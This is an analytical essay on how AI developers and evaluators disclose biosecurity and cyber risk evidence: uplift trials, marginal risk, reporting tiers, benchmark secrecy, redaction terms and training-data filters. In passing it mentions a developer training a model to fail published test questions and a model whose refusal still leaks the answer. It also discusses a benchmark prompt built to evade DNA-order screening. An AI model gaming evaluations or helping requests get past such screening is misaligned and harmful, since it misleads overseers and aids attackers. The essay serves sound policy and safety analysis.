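The tested models also go out of date. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight-week trial, according to an essay by a member of the trial's team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The whole project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By December 2026, the models that most participants used were about a year and a half old. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis in which current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA.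 Evidence of better advice is weaker than a new trial, but it is enough to rule out using 5.2% as an estimate for today's models.

The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial found a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it was already selling. The essay acknowledges that this does not work for irreversible releases. A developer that wants to publish weights needs the evidence first, but companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

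### The marginal-risk argument

A model may help a novice somewhat more than the internet does, but withholding its weights might still protect nobody if the novice can get the same help from a model that is already public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and argued that decisions about open models should depend on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. They proposed six steps for assessing this risk, which are easy to apply to the biological case.

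1. Identify the threat precisely. "Bioterrorism" is too vague, whereas "a novice rebuilds a known virus from its genetic sequence" is specific enough to test.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the open model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks with the internet alone.
3. Consider existing defenses. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, for example, regardless of which tool the customer used to design them.
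4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk beyond this, compared both with older tools and with closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps by using the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see what would change the conclusion.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some. Studies often showed that a model could produce something harmful but did not compare this with what a search engine would have produced. The early work on biology had this weakness. For example, a 2023 classroom exercise described by Gupta and colleagues showed that chatbots could give students dangerous information, but the exercise had no control group.

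The argument for making the comparison is persuasive, but it is less helpful when someone has to decide what to do before the comparison has been made. If developers can withhold something only after critics prove marginal risk, they will publish whenever trials are too small or too slow to detect it, but they will rarely publish a capable model if they must first prove that it adds no marginal risk.

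The answer can also depend on what the model is compared with. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* warns that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Testing this claim about marginal risk properly would require a control group that uses the best models from other developers, but the chemists in Anthropic's June control group had only the internet. Thinking Machines did compare its models with existing open-weight ones before releasing Inkling, although it tested the models and not people using them.

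Extra capability also does not increase harm proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that the laboratory trial was repeated and that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So in their view a fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs motives, materials and a way to avoid detection. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they suggest that an uplift figure should not be read as a risk figure.

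### When small steps add up

The marginal-risk argument can miss a large total increase in risk if each developer compares its release only with the most recent one. Suppose ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the release before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but together the ten releases raise the attacker's chance by about 63%. If it began at 6.6%, it would now be almost 11%.

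A trial would not help catch this. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a single step, from 6.6% to 6.9%, a trial would need roughly 90,000 people in each group. Detecting the full rise would take about 700 in each group, more than nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A rule that allows any release without statistically significant uplift over the previous one would probably allow all ten releases.

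Developers could instead keep the baseline fixed, comparing every release with what people could do at some agreed date, or with no AI at all, and limit the total rise. With a limit of 25%, the first four releases in the example would pass and the fifth would not, because five increases of 5% compound to about 28%. The total rise is also easier to measure than the rise from any single release.

The trials already use a baseline of this kind, since their control groups had the internet without AI. To keep AI out, Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group how to avoid Google's AI summaries, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Few people now use the internet without AI, so a fixed baseline gradually stops reflecting the alternatives people actually have.

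The fixed baseline can also give an odd result for an individual developer. Suppose nine companies have published their models and the tenth finds that its own would exceed the limit. Withholding the tenth model prevents only the last 5%, because the other nine remain available. For that decision, the current baseline gives the right estimate of the developer's effect. The fixed baseline is better for a government or a group of companies setting a rule for all ten, because they can still influence the whole series. A careful assessment would report both figures and exclude a developer's own earlier releases from the background.

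### The missing trials of smaller artifacts

All of these trials gave people whole, working models. No published trial appears to have given people a training dataset, reward model, safety classifier, sparse autoencoder or test report and measured how much more harm they could then do.

On a long virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. This was the only one of the eight sets of tests where AI did not help. The researchers suspect the reason is that they gave both groups the scientific paper the task was based on. If so, a single well-chosen document may provide much of the help that an AI model would. But nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study doesn't show how much the paper helped. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

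Chan and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how a dataset changed a model's ability, rather than a person's. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, had excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The extra data added capability, but only for people who already had the model's weights and knew how to train it.

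A trial of a smaller artifact, such as a reward model, would therefore need different participants and a different baseline. It should test people who can train models and already have an open-weight model and some computing power, because a novice has no use for a reward model. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same model and budget, give the artifact to only one group, and run dangerous-capability tests on the models each group produced. This would need no laboratory and might cost much less than $1.9 million. Researchers would still have to estimate how much a more capable model would help an attacker.

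Even this design would not work for test reports, which may do harm by drawing attention to a method. The trials cannot detect that kind of harm because they assign the task. Gupta and colleagues, for example, told participants which agent to use and which target to attack, so a report that led someone to choose a more effective weapon would not have affected their results.

Without direct trials, a developer has to reason about what each artifact would let a particular recipient do. Results for whole models can help with some of this. If the complete weights give an actor no uplift, a tool that works only with those weights is unlikely to give that actor much. But when a model is very dangerous, most of the artifacts made alongside it can still be harmless. A dataset needs its own assessment in either case, since people can read it or train a different model on it.

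## Evaluation results, test questions and transcripts

The "evaluation results" a developer publishes can include a summary judgement about risk, a score, a description of the method, the test questions with their answers, or transcripts of what the model wrote. Some of these would help a malicious reader much more than others. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its public report illustrates the differences well because SecureBio had to decide how much of each of these five things to publish.

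Its overall conclusion was that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". A malicious reader learns from this that the model might be worth trying. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about laboratory problems, and did better than every virologist who had taken it. Somebody choosing between models could use this more precise information but would learn no virology from it.

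The testing method can be more useful to an attacker than the results. Testers try to get a model's best performance by choosing prompts, adding tools or training it further, which researchers call *elicitation*. An attacker wants the same thing. SecureBio listed the tools it gave GPT-5.5 and disclosed that the filters on biological content were off. Those details would not save an attacker much work, but a full description of an unusually effective setup could.

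Test questions published with their answers can help a reader who has no model. An answer key to VCT would explain how to fix hundreds of problems that stall virology experiments. Transcripts can help such a reader too, and they also show the wording that got the model to answer. SecureBio quoted a few short passages and replaced the hazardous parts with neutral labels. In one of them, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a protein-design tool for a dual-use purpose (one that could serve either research or harm) but then named several suitable tools. The redactions hide the tools' names, but a reader still learns that a refusal from this model may contain part of the answer. OpenAI needed to know that. A malicious user could also exploit it, though probably less easily in a finished product with its filters on.

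### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biological tests of AI models into three tiers. Its rule is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. The right tier for some items, marked †, may depend on what the test finds.

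| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1, public | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, full methods for public benchmarks, profile of participants, models tested†, task examples†, method of analysis†, main findings†, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2, trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models†, in-depth methods, detailed analysis of results†, ways the testers enhanced the model† |
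| 3, private, for those responsible for safeguarding the model | Specific vulnerabilities†, training data, private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack and what steps they would take. The Forum would publish the general kind of threat but not the complete steps, and it would keep the details of the most severe threats mostly private, even among trusted experts. It puts example questions in the public tier after removing any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, and puts whole private question sets in the third tier.

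There is no entry for transcripts. A harmless transcript could reasonably count as a task example, but one that shows how to get past a refusal is a specific vulnerability. The Forum would keep a vulnerability private until the developer fixes it or a set time passes, perhaps 12 months. This works for a model on a company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so the vulnerability may be just as useful to an attacker after the 12 months.

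The members disagreed about whether developers should publish how they enhanced a model for testing. Many experts wanted them to, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the testers did too little to enhance it. Others worried that publishing this could help attackers. The Forum's compromise is to publish less detail, such as the number of hours spent or whether the model had tools, and to share the rest in confidence.

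The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, developers might publish only the overall risk level. This makes sense to the extent that wrongly calling a model safe does more harm than wrongly calling it dangerous, and a weak model's test results are of little use to attackers. But it also makes claims of danger the hardest to check, and an AI company may benefit commercially from a reputation for building extraordinarily powerful models.

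### What readers need in order to judge a test

The Forum's tiers are mainly about what is safe to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, asked what a report must contain for outsiders to judge a chemical or biological test. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat.** The report should explain which capability and threat the test concerns, what result would rule the capability in or out, and give an example question with a response.
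- **Construction and grading.** It should state how many questions there are, what type they are, and how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, readers need to know who they were and how far they agreed. If a model did, readers need to know which model and whether anybody compared its grades with others.
- **Elicitation.** It should name the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used to get good performance.
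- **Performance.** It should give typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline.** It should compare the model with people and explain how the testers recruited and motivated them, or justify using another comparison.
- **Interpretation.** It should connect the evidence to a conclusion and describe what would have changed that conclusion. It should also predict how models will do in the near future, describe any notable disagreements, and state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment.

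STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a thorough report of a poor test could score highly. It also does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that some of these details could help an attacker. They recommend leaving such details out of the report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that party's statement, or *attestation*, in the report. A developer can then get credit for a careful test without publishing the test's most sensitive parts. Readers have to trust the third party as well as the company selling the model.

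*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. The results count 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives to each other. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, but the counts for individual tests were much lower. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, while the Opus 4 report reached 11 of 23 for its best-documented test.

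None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three omissions common to all the reports: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Caution about misuse might explain the first two, but it is a weak reason for omitting an example question, because the developer can redact the dangerous words, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons knowledge but gave no sample, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult planning.

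Many of the other gaps had nothing to do with misuse. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, which is much more worrying. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on VCT, so a reader would have seen no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio required models to select every correct choice, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%.

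An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the answer format or how well experts scored, yet both facts changed what the models' scores meant. So a developer could make its report much more informative before openness came into real conflict with safety. Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all now more than a year old, and thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, for example, are very long, though a long report doesn't necessarily meet the criteria.

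### Why test questions are riskier than scores

A good question about a dangerous skill often has to contain part of that skill. For VCT, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions whose answers are, by design, hard to find online. This makes the test valuable, but it would also make a published answer key hazardous. SecureBio had already excluded a small amount of virology that it considered too dangerous to ask about.

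Test questions can also serve as training material for the skill they measure. A few hundred questions is very little training data, and it is unclear how much a model would learn from them. But someone trying to make a model better at virology could also use an expert-written test to find out which of their attempts worked. They could train on other material, such as published papers, and keep whichever version scored highest. A test that a program can grade is especially convenient, because reinforcement learning needs that kind of score.

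Publication can also make the test less accurate, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems without having seen them, but has memorized the answers to half of the test. It will get the memorized half right and 40% of the rest, for a score of 70%, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It is worse if a model looks safer than it is. A developer that wanted this result could train its model to refuse or fail the published questions and leave the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact.

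SecureBio takes precautions against both kinds of error. It keeps *holdout sets*, extra tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models score differently on these than on the rest. In the example above, the model would score 70% on the main test and 40% on the holdout set. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that make it easier to detect leaked questions. It forbids AI companies to train on its tests, gives them no solutions to its private ones, and reports only overall scores so that they can't target individual tasks.

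### Four tests and what their makers released

The four tests below range from fully public to almost entirely private. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly divides the tests Meta ran before publishing a model's weights into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of high-risk skills.

| Test | Subject | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), biology and chemistry parts | Conceptual knowledge with dual uses, in 1,273 and 408 multiple-choice questions | The questions and answers | Nothing from the released set |
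| VCT | Practical virology problems | Scores, subject matter, how experts wrote the questions | The question set |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical work with pathogens of special concern | Scores and a general description | The question set |
| ABC-Bench | Three tasks for AI agents in designing and assembling DNA | Scores, grading criteria, prompts for two tasks | The prompt for the third task |

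WMDP, from 2024, was the easiest to release. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as testing generally hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion", so most of its answers probably add little to what a library offers. Any developer can run the test, and anyone can check the result. But the open-weight models in Meta's report scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, so a stronger model would be hard to distinguish from them. It is hard to tell how much of these high scores is due to easy questions and how much to models having seen the answers. The same models scored between 24% and 41% on the text-only part of VCT.

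HPCT, a text-only test modelled on VCT, covers pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially likely to attract misuse. SecureBio keeps it private, and the case for doing so is stronger than for VCT, whose methods are routinely used in beneficial research. SecureBio's public descriptions do name the groups of viruses covered. This is a mild attention hazard because it tells readers which groups experts consider dangerous, but a score on HPCT would mean very little to readers who didn't know what the test covered.

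To make the questions in one of its private tests less dangerous, Meta had experts choose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and write laboratory procedures for those. Meta still kept the questions private. That seems reasonable, because the test is useful only if skill with the low-risk organisms partly carries over to the dangerous ones.

*ABC-Bench* shows that parts of the same test can need different disclosure decisions. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) published the prompts for designing DNA fragments and for programming a laboratory robot, tasks that both rely on well-documented methods. They withheld the prompt for Screening Evasion, in which the model must design fragments that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. They had written that prompt to hide its purpose, so publishing it would have given readers wording that disguises a harmful request.

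Liu and colleagues' safety argument has a weak point. In the paper's impact statement, they say that the tasks test capabilities already documented in public literature, but elsewhere they write that the methods needed for Screening Evasion are not described in that literature. This makes withholding the prompt more important, and it also means that even the general description of the task alerts readers to something they might not have considered.

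### When a score can do harm

Even scores that contain no biology are not always safe to publish, because they can show readers which model to ask for dangerous help. ABC-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, reports each model's results by name. On Screening Evasion, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, while some other models hardly ever refused, and one of those outscored all the human experts.

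The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, but makes an exception for models that are already public, so that outside experts can respond. Publishing was probably the better choice here, because an attacker could find out which models refuse by trying several, while DNA suppliers and governments need to know that models can do this at all. SecureBio now keeps a public dashboard of all its model scores, covering nine companies and more than three years. Such a dashboard also lets defenders see a capability developing before it becomes dangerous.

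Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a harder case. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability but also publicized that ability. It reported a surprisingly high number of working exploits and revealed that nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Attackers learned that AI could now do this work, which might have persuaded some of them to invest in it. They also learned that ordinary software contained a great many undiscovered flaws. Those who couldn't get Mythos Preview could still try the published setup with a weaker model. For competing developers and states, the announcement was evidence that training a similar model would be worthwhile. These are real drawbacks, though it is hard to tell how many people changed their plans because of them.

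Defenders outside Anthropic's group of partners got a warning without the tool, but they could still do a lot. An organization doesn't need to know about any particular flaw to install patches faster, retire old software and disconnect machines that don't need to be online. Security staff also have to persuade others to pay for this work, and a count of 181 Firefox exploits, compared with two for an earlier model, is much more persuasive than a vague statement that models are improving.

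Silence would not have lasted long either, because several large companies were using the model and Anthropic offered a successor to the public, with filters, in June. Keeping quiet might have delayed attackers by about two months while depriving defenders of the same two months of preparation. Restricting a model without explanation would also have led people to guess why.

The warning was probably worth the attention it drew. The figures added little risk, since announcing that the model was too good at hacking to release would have alerted attackers anyway. The description of the setup is harder to justify, because defenders did not need it to act on the warning.

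The same reasoning is less reassuring in biology. Software companies can patch a flaw on millions of machines, but the public can do very little about a model that is good at modifying a particular virus. The people who can respond, such as DNA suppliers, vaccine developers and health agencies, are few enough for an AI developer to tell them privately. The developer should therefore be more willing to publish a surprising and specific result about hacking than a similar one about pathogens.

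### Who decides what to remove

Developers have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold information, and an outsider can't tell which applied to a redacted paragraph. The rules governing outside evaluators therefore matter a great deal.

SecureBio decides for itself what is too hazardous to publish. It withholds material if the topic is on its own list of subjects a model should refuse to discuss, or if experts it consults in universities, civil society or government advise against publication. It also withholds protected intellectual property. Developers may point out confidential business information for redaction, but they may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavorable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

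The terms under which METR reviews Anthropic's reports have changed from one review to the next. For a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and discussed the redactions in its public review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes the published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because readers might not hear about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

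Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced stronger terms in October. METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto a report. The company said it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

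METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a developer can still redact. The assessment covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not weapons. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

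This is close to the attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and it is much better than a report that doesn't disclose its cuts. It works best when the hidden evidence is clear. In this case, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have helped with that, but they could not see the evidence.

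OpenAI began its own program in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a narrower six-week project to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect behavior such as deception.

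The two companies' redaction powers look broadly similar, and evaluators at both can tell readers something about the limits they worked under. The companies differ more in the access they give evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

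Limited access can hide more than redaction does. An evaluator who has read a document can report that the company removed it and whether it mattered, but can't do this for a document they never saw. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access helps with the gaps it knows about.

Delays matter most when a developer is about to publish weights, because a report that comes out a month later can no longer influence the decision.

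## Training data documentation, data filters and datasets

Developers usually publish far less about their training data than about their test results, though they have a wide range of options. Suppose a company has removed hazardous virology from its training text. The table lists what it could publish, starting with the least revealing.

| Disclosure | Example | What a malicious reader could gain |
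|---|---|---|
| Statement of broad sources | "Public web pages, licensed data and synthetic data" | Nothing |
| Data card | A few pages on a dataset's origin, size, languages and known gaps | Almost nothing |
| Domains with their shares | "2% of the text came from this archive of biology papers" | Names of large websites, which are easy to find anyway |
| Training recipe | Data proportions, training stages and settings | Months of saved research, for those who can afford to train a model |
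| Description of the removed material | "Papers on making viruses more transmissible" | Topics the developer considers dangerous |
| Filter | A list of keywords, or a model that scores documents | A tool for finding hazardous documents |
| Dataset | The documents themselves | Any hazardous material the filter missed |

If the filter worked well, the dataset in the last row is safer to publish than the filter in the row above it, so the danger does not always increase down the table.

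### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model offered in the EU, including open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, identify their web crawlers, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of scraped content. They give the quantity of text, images and other types of data only in very broad ranges. They need not reveal the exact mix or list individual works, and they can describe many private datasets in general terms.

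The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, regulators can now demand documents, obtain access to models, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (from the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. xAI sued to block the law, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend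 it while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers still have to comply.

Neither law requires developers to disclose much about hazardous material. The EU template covers how developers removed illegal content, but a published virology paper is legal even if it might be useful to an attacker. A developer could meet California's requirement on data cleaning by stating that it removed some biology papers to prevent misuse.

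California's statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, counts testing a model as part of training it. Read literally, this could require a developer to summarize its private tests of bioweapons knowledge. But the summary would need only details such as the subject and the number of questions, which SecureBio already publishes about its virology test. Biosecurity is therefore a poor reason to leave either kind of summary vague.

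### What developers disclose in practice

Compliance in Europe started slowly. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found five, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three work, repeated the search as enforcement began. Its report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), gave the summaries mostly C grades for transparency, and C- to D for usefulness.

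No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most that used Common Crawl did not say which version, so readers cannot tell which pages they trained on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The lab found a summary for only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. These grades reflect the lab's reading of the law, and regulators may be more lenient.

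*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about building, testing and selling their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and a different group of companies, but some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Training data was among the most opaque topics.

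Companies that released their models' weights were not necessarily open about training data or other matters. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 on the index. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its models. Disclosing the overlap would help readers decide whether to trust the test results and would be useless to an attacker.

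### Commercial and legal reasons for secrecy

Fear of misuse doesn't seem to explain most of this secrecy, since companies with more dangerous models don't consistently disclose less. Midjourney, which is known for generating images, received one of the two lowest scores in the index, 14. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both warned about their models' biological capabilities, scored in the middle.

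Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to withhold details of their training data. xAI told the California court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. On appeal it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Disclosing a dataset can also give authors whose work is in it a reason to sue for copyright infringement. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the European summaries mentioned data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits over AI training.

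Some of these reasons may be legitimate. The European Commission designed its template partly to protect trade secrets. But a company that withholds data for commercial reasons should not get credit for caution about misuse. A regulator can distinguish the two motives by asking which particular item would help an attacker, and how. A list of papers on altering viruses might help, but a list of news websites would not.

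### What a training recipe adds

A training recipe can matter for safety even when the data is harmless, because models that are better in general are often better at dangerous tasks too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, gives a very detailed recipe. It runs to more than 150 pages, with separate sections on selecting web pages, code and scientific documents, setting the learning rate, and designing tasks for reinforcement learning.

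Even with the report, a reader would need a lot of computing power to repeat the training. Reflection AI used 10,500 high-end processors over four weeks for reinforcement learning, or about 7 million processor-hours if they ran throughout. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, that stage alone would cost $28 million. An attacker who wants Beam can download the weights for free, so the recipe adds almost nothing to what that person could do.

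A recipe is more dangerous when the weights are private. If Anthropic published the full recipe for Mythos 5, few criminals could afford to follow it, but other companies and governments could. One of them might then publish the weights of a similar model sooner than it otherwise would have, which would indirectly help attackers.

No published study appears to have measured how much time a recipe saves. xAI's claim that even a partial list of sources would help rivals suggests that a full recipe would help them a great deal. But xAI has an interest in saying so, and the judge who ruled against it in March criticized its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Competitors also run their own experiments and hire each other's staff, so a secret recipe probably gives only a temporary lead.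 Even a short lead can be useful, because if publication brought a rival's powerful hacking model forward by three months, software companies would have three months less to fix their products.

Developers can disclose some parts of the recipe and withhold others. An efficient way to remove duplicate web pages speeds up work on every subject a little. An account of which virology texts and practice problems most improved a model's biology scores would be a much more direct route to dangerous capability. A developer could withhold that account and still publish nearly everything most researchers want.

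### Describing a filter and publishing it

When a developer says that it removed hazardous virology from its training data, readers learn that the model may be weak in the subject. They also learn that the developer considers the subject dangerous, but most could have guessed that. A description that names particular techniques draws some attention to them, but a reader still has to find the documents that explain them.

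A precise list of the documents removed from the training data saves the reader from having to search for them. Every paper on the list may be public, but the developer has already searched an enormous collection and picked out the papers that seem most useful for causing harm.

Releasing a filter model lets anyone compile a list of documents that look hazardous. The model typically gives each document a hazard score, and the developer discards those above a cutoff. Someone else can run the same model on a public archive and keep the documents it was meant to discard.

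A made-up example shows roughly how much this would help. Suppose an archive contains 10 million papers, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and a filter flags 90% of the hazardous papers and 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 hazardous papers and about 100,000 harmless ones. The hazardous share rises from 0.1% of the archive to about 8% of the flagged papers, but 109,000 papers are still too many to read. The filter's scores make it more useful, because a reader can start with the highest-scoring papers and ignore the rest.

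A trained virologist already knows much of this literature and can search for the rest, so even a precise list might save only a few days. A novice would gain more from a list because they would have more trouble choosing papers, but they would also have more trouble using the papers. A list of keywords might be the most useful version of a filter for a novice. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices in their laboratory trial did not always know what to ask an AI model, and a keyword list would supply some of the technical terms.

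The filter is most useful to somebody who wants to train a model on what the developer removed. That person may need thousands of documents, which would be slow to find by hand. However, an existing open-weight model can also judge whether a paper describes a dangerous technique. This would cost more per document than running a small filter, but probably not enough to stop somebody who can afford to train a model. Publishing an ordinary filter model therefore probably adds only modest risk. Publishing a list that experts have checked by hand is riskier, because a general-purpose model may not match their judgement.

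Developers can also reveal such a list by accident. If a company publishes its data from just before and just after the hazard filter, anyone can compare the two versions and recover the removed documents. The comparison reveals much less when other filters have also run in between. The final Olmo 3 mix, for example, is about 3 trillion tokens smaller than the pool it came from, and any hazardous papers would be hard to spot among everything else removed.

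Publishing hashes instead of titles would not protect the list. Hashes worked for Anthropic's reports on software flaws because the reports were secret. Published papers are available to everyone, so a reader could hash each paper in an archive and look for matches.

A careless filter can remove ordinary medical research or miss much of what it was supposed to catch, and secrecy makes these errors harder for outsiders to find. A developer could reasonably publish the general topics it filters, the share of documents removed, and the error rates on a sample checked by experts. It could give the filter to a government institute or other developers for testing. Outsiders would still need separate evidence on whether the filtering made the model safer.

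### Biological datasets

Some biological data, unlike a virology paper, is almost unreadable to people but very informative to a model. In *deep mutational scanning*, for example, researchers make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how each change affects its function. Chan and colleagues note that scientists have used this method to find which changes to the coronavirus spike protein help the virus escape immunity. A table of such measurements could help train a model to predict the effects of new changes, which is useful for designing vaccines and potentially for designing a more dangerous virus.

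*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training on viral data improves a model's performance on viruses. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, noticeably reduced its performance on tests about viruses. Evo 2, the DNA model, was poor at predicting how mutations affect the human viruses missing from its training data. When some of the same researchers added a number of those viruses, it also became better at predicting the sequences of others it had not seen.

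These tests measure prediction, which is much easier than making a dangerous virus. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. But the tests suggest that data can give a model a capability it otherwise lacks.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it.

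| Level | What a model could learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data |
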